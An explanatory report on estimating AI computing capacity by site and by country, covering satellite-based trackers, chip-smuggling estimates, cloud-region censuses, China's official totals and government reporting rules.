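Mistaking one kind of cooler for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The staff try to collect several kinds of evidence for each site. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources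 ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and the staff settled on 147.

The second step is often weaker than the first because the staff can see the coolers but not the chips. Unless the owner has disclosed the chip type, they assume it installed the types that AI Chip Owners lists it as buying about three months earlier. AI Chip Owners takes its figure for xAI from the satellite data. The datasets therefore can't be fully checked against one another, and a mistake in one can spread to another.

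As of December 3, 2026, AI Data Centers covered an estimated 46 percent of the AI computing in use worldwide. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 30 to 79 percent, mainly because the world total is uncertain. Most of the sites are in the United States and opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI includes smaller sites in other countries to get a more balanced picture, but data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss anywhere.

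### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Cottier and Bye applied this method to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. They left out the north zone, where the buildings have few cooling towers and so probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings. The table shows the rest of the estimate, with figures from the study and from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

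| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power the cooling can support | Cooling model, four buildings | 286 megawatts |
| Allowance for empty racks | 286 × 0.76 | about 216 megawatts |
| Buildings already running | 216 − 46 | 170 megawatts |
| Number of chips | 170 megawatts / about 1,500 watts | about 113,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 105,000 × 0.76, plus 8,000 older chips | about 81,000 |

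The 0.76 in the second row is the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger area. By coincidence, the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C relative to an H100, shown in the last row, is also 0.76. The 1,500 watts per chip is calculated from the published totals and includes each chip's share of server and network power.

Cottier and Bye judged which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured traces around the fans. Moving fan blades leave these traces because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments. Three buildings showed signs of operation. The fourth was complete by September but not yet in use, according to a local government notice.

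The study puts Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site. The confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper end is about an eighth of the 1.112 million that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave for that site in August. Colossus 2 has since grown, and Horinger would have 5.5 percent of its end-of-November figure of 1.475 million.

The gap in electrical power is smaller than the gap in computing capacity because Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt. Horinger's 170 megawatts were 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946 in August, so measuring by megawatts instead of computing capacity would make Huawei's site look more than twice as strong relative to Colossus 2.

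The size of one site is weak evidence of a country's total capacity, however. Horinger had only about 11 percent of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may be as large or slightly larger. China's capacity could be spread over many medium-sized sites, in which case an estimate based on its largest site would be too low.

### How much AI computing does each country have?

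The best-known national shares come from Pilz and colleagues' dataset of clusters, in which the United States had about 75 percent of total performance in March 2025 and China had 15 percent. Those shares evidently use 16-bit speeds. In H100-equivalents, which use 8-bit speeds, the United States had almost eight times as much performance as China. If the American share was still about 75 percent by that measure, China's was about 10 percent.

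A newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, so these records show where many of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

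| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Known clusters, by location | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips sold, by owner | over 70% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to 2026 | Chips acquired, by destination | 72% | about 10% |

The figures for the United States agree well, although they measure different things, while those for China vary threefold. The lowest Chinese figure counts only what Chinese companies bought legally, so it leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

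Counting smuggled chips could substantially raise China's share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It made two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from evidence of their resale in China, and the two ranges largely overlapped. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. The median estimate would then raise China's share from 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, and the upper estimate would raise it to about 13 percent.

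Customs records also have gaps. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch helps people looking for smugglers, but it makes a national total depend on which country's records the compiler trusts.

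The choice of unit matters at least as much. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world total by number of chips, but 10 percent by performance. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. By peak speed, the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may still beat the H100 at answering users' requests, which depends heavily on memory.

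ChinaTalk estimates that China's legal purchases of foreign chips total 460,000 H100-equivalents, including some 224,000 from about 1.5 million H20s. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the total to about 1.7 million, which is far too high for training models but perhaps about right for running them.

### How a partial list can mislead

The GPU Clusters dataset contains clusters that owners or journalists have described, not a random sample, and the fraction described varies by country. If that fraction were the same everywhere, even a 10 percent sample would give accurate national shares. Unequal coverage distorts the shares, and adding more well-publicised clusters wouldn't correct them.

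The published coverage ranges allow large errors in estimates of each country's share. Suppose the dataset captured 20 percent of the computing power in the United States and other countries but only 10 percent of China's. Adjusting each country's share of the dataset for coverage would give true shares of 65 percent for the United States and 26 percent for China. If the coverage rates were reversed, the shares would be 81 and 8 percent. Both cases are consistent with overall coverage of 10 to 20 percent.

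Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven but believe the overall distribution "remains broadly representative". They have some evidence for this. The dataset covered between 10 and 20 percent of China's 16-bit computing power, as estimated by the market research firm IDC, which is the same range as its coverage of the world. But Epoch AI's documentation calls the coverage of Chinese companies "particularly poor", which would make China's share look too small. The missing TPUs, most of which are presumably in the United States, would have the opposite effect.

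The customs estimate supports their position better than the IDC comparison does, because it doesn't depend on what owners announce. It puts the American share at 72 percent, close to the original 75. The original 15 percent for China now looks somewhat high, at least at 8-bit precision, and nothing suggests that the true figure is as high as 26.

Others have repeated the result less carefully. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, but the figure is a share of the performance in a sample, not a share of all clusters. Epoch AI encouraged the mistake by describing the same figure as a share of "global GPU cluster performance". Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) were more cautious and labelled the Chinese data as lower-bound estimates.

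### Commercial and other trackers

Epoch AI's datasets are free, but companies also sell this kind of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis that also uses satellite images and is available only to paying clients. The model may well be better than the public data, but outsiders can't check.

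SemiAnalysis does publish some findings. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI’s Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, said the first Colossus had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and "~30,000 GB200 NVL72". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so 30,000 of them would hold over two million GPUs. The figure almost certainly refers to 30,000 GPUs. Epoch AI says this usage is common in the industry, and it checks other sources before deciding what a figure means.

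Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs by owner and separates those in use from those being installed or only announced. It also counts how often research papers mention each type of chip, and projects about 49,000 mentions for 2026, 11 percent more than in 2025. The mentions show what researchers use, which may be very different from what companies own.

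### How the trackers compare with the TOP500

A TOP500 entry is evidence that a machine worked, but the trackers can show only that a building probably contains enough chips to reach a certain speed. Two clusters with the same chips get the same speed estimate, even if one has a network too slow for training a large model.

In other respects, the trackers are easier to check than the TOP500's self-reported entries. Epoch AI publishes its formulas and many of its sources, and anyone can buy a satellite image of the Abilene data center and count the cooling fans. The anonymous Chinese clusters are the main exception.

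The trackers cover large AI sites far better than the TOP500 does. The TOP500 is still the better source for small scientific machines, because a university cluster with a few hundred GPUs is too small for the trackers to include.

None of the trackers has a record as long or as consistent as that of the TOP500 list, which has used the same test since 1993. Their main data start in 2019 for clusters, in 2022 for Nvidia's sales and mostly in 2024 for sites. The trackers may also revise past figures when new evidence turns up, as happened with Google's Papillion site.

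An H100-equivalent also doesn't always represent the same amount of useful work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year. Their 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so a chart in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the improvement. LINPACK has a similar limitation, but it is more familiar after three decades of use.

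The TOP500 and the trackers can also be manipulated in different ways. Splitting one large purchase into a dozen entries raised a country's count on the TOP500, but it wouldn't change an estimate of total computing power. Exaggerated announcements are a bigger problem for the trackers, especially GPU Clusters, which relies on announcements for its data.

Satellite images can reveal some exaggerations. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's researchers could see only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little for the 550,000 chips that xAI advertised. An owner can more easily look smaller by publishing nothing, leasing space in someone else's building, or using a cooling system that isn't visible from above.

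## How do governments measure their own AI computing capacity?

Most governments have no reliable figure for the AI computing in their countries, and the few that publish one use incompatible units. China's industry ministry issues a national total in exaflop/s, Britain rates its public research machines in "AI exaflops", India counts the GPUs it subsidises, and the European Union mostly counts sites. China's total is by far the largest. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that it reached 2,592 exaflop/s at the end of September 2026. That total is plausible, but the official growth rates are less trustworthy because the government has evidently changed its unit and may also have widened its coverage.

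### The OECD's blueprint

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to give governments a common method. Its 2023 report, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, found that no country had enough data on its AI computing or a targeted plan for it. Many countries had published national AI strategies without checking whether they had the hardware to carry them out.

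Under the blueprint, a government would work out how much AI computing the country has, how much it needs and how it compares with other countries. It would examine capacity, meaning present and future supply and demand, and whether people can use the machines. A country with many AI chips may lack engineers to run them, or its universities may be unable to afford access. The government would also consider resilience, which includes foreign ownership, supply chains, security and the strain on the electricity grid. The blueprint consists mainly of questions and has no formula for combining the answers, so it can guide a national review but not rank countries.

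What a country should count depends partly on its aims. A government needs a few big clusters if it wants its companies to train the largest models, but it may do better with many small ones if it wants to spread AI skills. The OECD cites Thailand and Indonesia as countries that have put small clusters in universities.

Measuring how much AI computing capacity a country has is hard. The OECD's expert group concluded that no single unit could cover all AI computing. The group also struggled to separate AI from other computing work. Google's AI programs used less than 15 percent of its energy between 2019 and 2021, and a large cloud company estimated that its business customers spent 7 to 10 percent of their computing budgets on AI. About 40 percent of that AI spending went on machines with ordinary CPUs, which a count of AI chips would have missed. These figures date from before the chatbot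 boom, and AI's share of computing is probably much higher now.

Organisations that own computers often don't know their AI computing capacity either. Of 118 respondents to the expert group's survey, 27 percent measured it, another 22 percent did so irregularly, 31 percent didn't measure it at all and 20 percent weren't sure. Lacking better data, the OECD compared countries using the November 2022 TOP500 list, and warned that the result was only illustrative. China had 32 percent of the machines on that list but 11 percent of the total performance.

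### Counting cloud regions

Researchers at the University of Oxford chose an easier unit to count, the cloud region. A region is a group of a cloud company's linked data centres near a particular city, and customers choose one when they rent a machine. The companies have to tell customers which chips each region offers, so anyone can look this up.

For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed the cloud regions of three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the Nvidia GPUs they were looking for. They treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training models, and the older V100 as more suitable for running them.

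| Place | All regions | With GPUs | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| European Union | 34 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

China had the most regions with GPUs, but the United States had twice as many regions with A100s as China and nearly all of the regions with H100s. American export controls explain much of China's shortage of these chips, but not why most other countries also had older ones. Newer chips may reach distant markets later.

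The OECD adopted the method in 2025 in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. Its summary, *The geography of AI compute*, uses the 2023 data as a pilot and reports that 13 member countries had cloud computing suitable for training advanced models, while four more had cloud computing suitable only for running them. It also counts 101 cloud regions in member countries, only 52 of which had GPUs, according to the Oxford country table. The number of cloud regions with GPUs worldwide is also 101, but that is a separate count.

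In *人工智能计算主权*, a later census, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu added three European cloud companies. They found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. The European Union had 27 regions with AI chips, the United States 26 and China 22.

The European Union is slightly ahead of the United States on this measure, although independent estimates put nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing in the United States. The measure counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give a figure. Europe's count rose from 11 regions to 27 partly because three companies were added to the survey,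 so the increase overstates how much Europe built.

The census covers only computing that the public can rent, so a country's count excludes national supercomputers and any cluster that a company keeps for itself, however large. The OECD has since begun counting availability zones, the smaller units within a region, and sorting chips by whether they can train models, adapt them or only run them. It classifies each zone by its best chip, so the new version still doesn't measure how much computing each zone has.

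Region counts are more useful for showing who controls the machines. Hawkins and colleagues ask how much AI computing is on each country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. Many countries that have AI data centres own none of them. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a few European countries had regions run by their own companies, though the census leaves out small local providers.

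### China's official totals

China publishes more figures on its AI computing capacity than any other large country. These figures cover "intelligent computing", the government's term for computing with GPUs and other AI chips.

| Date | Official total (exaflop/s) | Body that issued it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry |
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | Industry ministry |
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
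| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry |

The jump at the start of the table can't be real, because no country could have increased its AI hardware eightfold in three months. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the ministry's figure of 90 exaflop/s for the end of 2024, and the Digital China Summit (2025) gives 748 exaflop/s for the first quarter of 2025.

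The jump most likely reflects a change of precision. The Beijing Municipal Government defines computing power in 32-bit arithmetic and equates one exaflop/s with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Tianhe-2A has a 64-bit peak of 95 petaflop/s, so five of them would reach about one exaflop/s at 32 bits. The newer totals use 16-bit arithmetic, as *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) states for June 2026. AI chips commonly run 16-bit matrix arithmetic eight to sixteen times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is enough to account for the jump.

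An outside estimate supports this reading. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing at 725.3 exaflop/s in 2024, according to 谷. That was eight times the ministry's figure for that year but very close to its next figure. However, the ministry seems to have carried over an old percentage. Its statement put intelligent computing at 35 percent of all Chinese computing, about the same share as before. If the ministry had restated only the AI part, the share would have risen to about 80 percent.

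The doubling in the second half of 2025 is also suspicious. Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, gives 788 exaflop/s for June, and Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives 1,590 for the year. The increase of 802 exaflop/s is equivalent to about 1.07 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but Epoch AI's study of the Horinger site implies that Huawei had sold only about 950,000 of them by autumn 2026. Other Chinese chips and imports must have supplied some of the increase, but part of it probably came from counting existing machines for the first time. The ministry has been building an automated monitoring system, which would detect machines that earlier counts missed.

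If so, the official growth rates of 177 percent in the year to June 2026 and 146 percent in the year to September are too high, because they start from totals that were too low.

Two public bodies also give different figures for the same date. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development as putting capacity in June 2026 at 2.4 million petaflop/s, or 2,400 exaflop/s, 10 percent more than the ministry's figure. The institute described this as a rise of 50.9 percent since the end of 2025, which implies a figure of 1,590 exaflop/s for that date, the same as the ministry's. Six months later, the two figures differed by 215 exaflop/s, equivalent to more than 200,000 H100s.

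### What goes into the Chinese total

A national total can count the same machine more than once. If a city owns a computing centre, a telecom company runs it and a cloud company rents it, all three may report its capacity. The Chinese announcements don't break the total down by facility, so outsiders can't tell how well the compilers have removed duplicates. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that 52 facilities had more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, but it doesn't list their locations or which chips they used.

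Earlier Chinese estimates depended heavily on the method. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published two totals a year, one based on data centres and the other on six years of server sales. For 2021 they were 140 and 202 exaflop/s, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For 2023 they were 230 and 435, according to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025). The sales figure includes servers in offices and small computer rooms, and presumably some that owners had already scrapped. CAICT used the sales figure to put China's share of the world total at 31 percent in 2023. With the smaller figure and the same world total, the share would have been about half that.

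China's government can monitor some of the country's computing capacity directly. CGTN (2026) reports that a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing covered 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million petaflop/s at the end of March 2026. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that the platform covered 1.45 million of 2.45 million by the end of July. Coverage fell from 73 percent to 59 percent in four months because total capacity grew by 570,000 petaflop/s, while monitored capacity grew by only 80,000.

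The total also does not show how busy the chips are. The ministry reported in July that 71.4 percent of capacity was "on the rack". The Beijing definitions call this a utilisation rate, but it is only the share of racks in use, so a full rack of idle chips would raise it.

Some centres appear to be underused. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025) found that use varied widely and that centres built by local governments or state-owned companies, in particular, needed to become more useful. Officials who must meet a target for installed capacity have good reason to build such centres even where customers are scarce.

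The next target is 9,800 exaflop/s by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). To reach it, September's total would have to grow by about 37 percent a year, far below the official rate for the past year. IDC and Inspur expect slightly more, 10,524 exaflop/s, according to *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (赵, 2026). The previous target, which CSET also translated, was more than 300 exaflop/s of all kinds of computing by 2025, 35 percent of it intelligent. That target used the old unit, so dividing the new target by it would greatly overstate the planned increase.

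### Britain, India, the European Union and Canada

Britain's Future of Compute review relied on the TOP500. In March 2023 it reported that the country had 1.3 percent of the list's total performance and had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth. The list made comparison with other countries easy, but it left out nearly all the AI computing that British companies used, at home or abroad. The review also recommended at least 3,000 top-of-the-range GPUs for public research, a target not based on the list.

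By the July 2025 Compute Roadmap, the UK government had switched to measuring computing capacity in AI-specific units. It planned to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines, twentyfold to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. It also wanted at least 6 gigawatts of data centres suitable for AI nationwide. The two targets can't be added or compared, because the first is for the speed of public machines and the second is for electrical power, mostly at private sites.

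India's best-known figure is a count of GPUs. By late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, had arranged access to more than 38,000, which private companies own and rent to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices. They range from H100s to cheaper chips such as the L40S, which is only about a third as fast at 16-bit or 8-bit precision. Depending on the mix, 38,000 GPUs could be equivalent to 38,000 H100s or to 14,000. The count also excludes Indian companies' other chips, which don't qualify for the subsidy, so it doesn't cover the whole country's capacity.

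The European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These are centres built around public supercomputers that give companies and researchers access to computing and advice. Counting them shows how widely the programme has spread, but not how much computing it provides. Officials measure the much larger gigafactories by their number of chips. In April 2025, the Commission announced that it aims to at least triple the bloc's data-centre capacity, including centres with no AI chips, within five to seven years.

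A count of European sites also omits the computing capacity Europeans rent elsewhere. Barczentewicz (2026) argues in *Build AI, Don't Block Access* that access to the most advanced computing and models increasingly determines who can train and use the most capable systems. A European company with a good contract for American chips may be better placed than one near an unfinished gigafactory.

Canada has mostly announced sums of money. Its December 2024 strategy set aside up to C$2 billion for AI computing, divided among private data centres, public machines and help with companies' computing bills. A budget is easy to audit, but the number of chips it buys depends on prices, and subsidies for rented computing may add no Canadian capacity.

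Comparisons of smaller AI powers still rely heavily on description. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes in a table that Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems and that South Korea's national plan includes public and private capacity. This background is useful, but it isn't enough to determine whether South Korea has more AI computing than Canada.

### Compulsory reporting

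A government can avoid much of this guesswork by ordering owners to report their computing clusters. The United States tried this in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

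The order didn't specify a numerical precision. At 16 bits, about 101,000 H100s would reach the threshold, but at 8 bits about 50,500 would. xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Its 16-bit peak was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, just under the threshold, while its 8-bit peak was nearly twice the threshold.

The networking condition is useful for finding clusters that can train large models, but it makes the rule unsuitable for calculating a national total. A company could have a million chips in ten separate data centres and report none of them. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government does not appear to have replaced it with another register of clusters.

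European rules have a much lower threshold but a different purpose. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for a few hundred H100s, have had to report their electricity and water use, among other things, each year. Officials could estimate the size of a site from its power, as independent researchers do, but they would still have to guess how much of the equipment was for AI.

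China has the legal means to go further. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for a national survey of data resources, quotes the country's Statistics Law, which requires companies and public bodies to give accurate and complete information for official surveys. But that survey covers data, and it is unclear whether owners of AI chips must similarly report their capacity or connect to the monitoring platform.

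### Converting two official totals

Britain's AI Research Resource had about 21 AI exaflops in mid-2025, nearly all of it in Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. China's figure for September 2026 was 2,592 exaflop/s, which looks about 123 times as large.

The British unit gives higher figures for the same hardware. The GH200's GPU has the same advertised 8-bit peak as an H100, 3,958 teraflop/s with skipped zeros. Multiplying this by the machine's 5,448 GPUs gives 21.6 exaflop/s, so the government evidently used the 8-bit peak with skipped zeros. Without skipped zeros, the machine has an 8-bit peak of 10.8 exaflop/s and a 16-bit peak of 5.4 exaflop/s.

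The Chinese total is for 16-bit calculations. If it excludes operations that chips skip because they involve zeros, dividing it by an H100's 16-bit peak of 989.5 teraflop/s gives 2.62 million H100-equivalents. The result is half that if the total includes them.

| Step | China | British public machines | China divided by Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure (exaflop/s) | 2,592 | 21 | 123 |
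| H100-equivalents | 2,620,000 | 5,448 | 481 |
| H100-equivalents in use, if 30% and 80% are busy | 786,000 | 4,358 | 180 |

Converting the units quadruples the ratio. The last row uses invented utilisation rates because neither government publishes real ones, but it shows that a plausible difference in use could cancel much of the correction. Multiplying the Chinese total by 71.4 percent would be wrong, because empty racks contain no chips and so add nothing to the total.

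None of these ratios compares the two countries. China's total includes private companies, while Britain's leaves out every commercial data centre in the country.

The conversion is more useful as a check on the Chinese figures. The official total for the end of 2025 is equivalent to 1.61 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and smuggling give China 8 to 9 percent of a world total of about 20 million, or 1.6 to 1.8 million. This agreement suggests that the official total is roughly right, though it may be partly luck because the smuggling estimate is so uncertain. China's total for September 2026 is less than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

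### Are audits worth the trouble?

An audit is most useful where outsiders have to guess. Owners know which chips they have, how many are working and who uses them, none of which satellite images show. With these records, a government could decide whether researchers need a new public machine or just cheaper access to existing ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* reports that few leaders have the right information about what computing their countries have now or will need.

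Companies object that the figures are commercial secrets. Statistical offices have long dealt with this by publishing totals and keeping individual answers confidential, and China's Statistics Law forbids officials from releasing data that identify a respondent. Publishing only totals works less well in a small country where one company owns most of the chips, because the total would nearly reveal that company's figure.

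Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large owners. A company that has spent billions on a cluster knows what it bought, and counting the clusters of a few dozen companies would cover most of the world's capacity. A census of every university and small business would cost much more per chip, and the OECD survey suggests that many of them would first have to start measuring their capacity.

Any published target or threshold also gives people a reason to game it. An owner could keep clusters just below a reporting threshold or divide a site between two legal entities. Governments can choose the most flattering figure too. Britain could describe the same Isambard-AI hardware as having 5, 11 or 21 exaflop/s, and it chose the largest number. Publishing the number of chips of each type would remove most of this freedom, because anyone could then convert the total to their preferred unit.

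Delay is harder to fix. Lehdonvirta and colleagues collected their data in October 2023, but the OECD's paper on the method came out in 2025, when the H100 was no longer Nvidia's newest chip. China's industry ministry announced its September 2026 total within three weeks. At the official growth rate, that total doubles about every nine months, so an annual audit that took a year to publish would show less than half the country's capacity by the time it came out.
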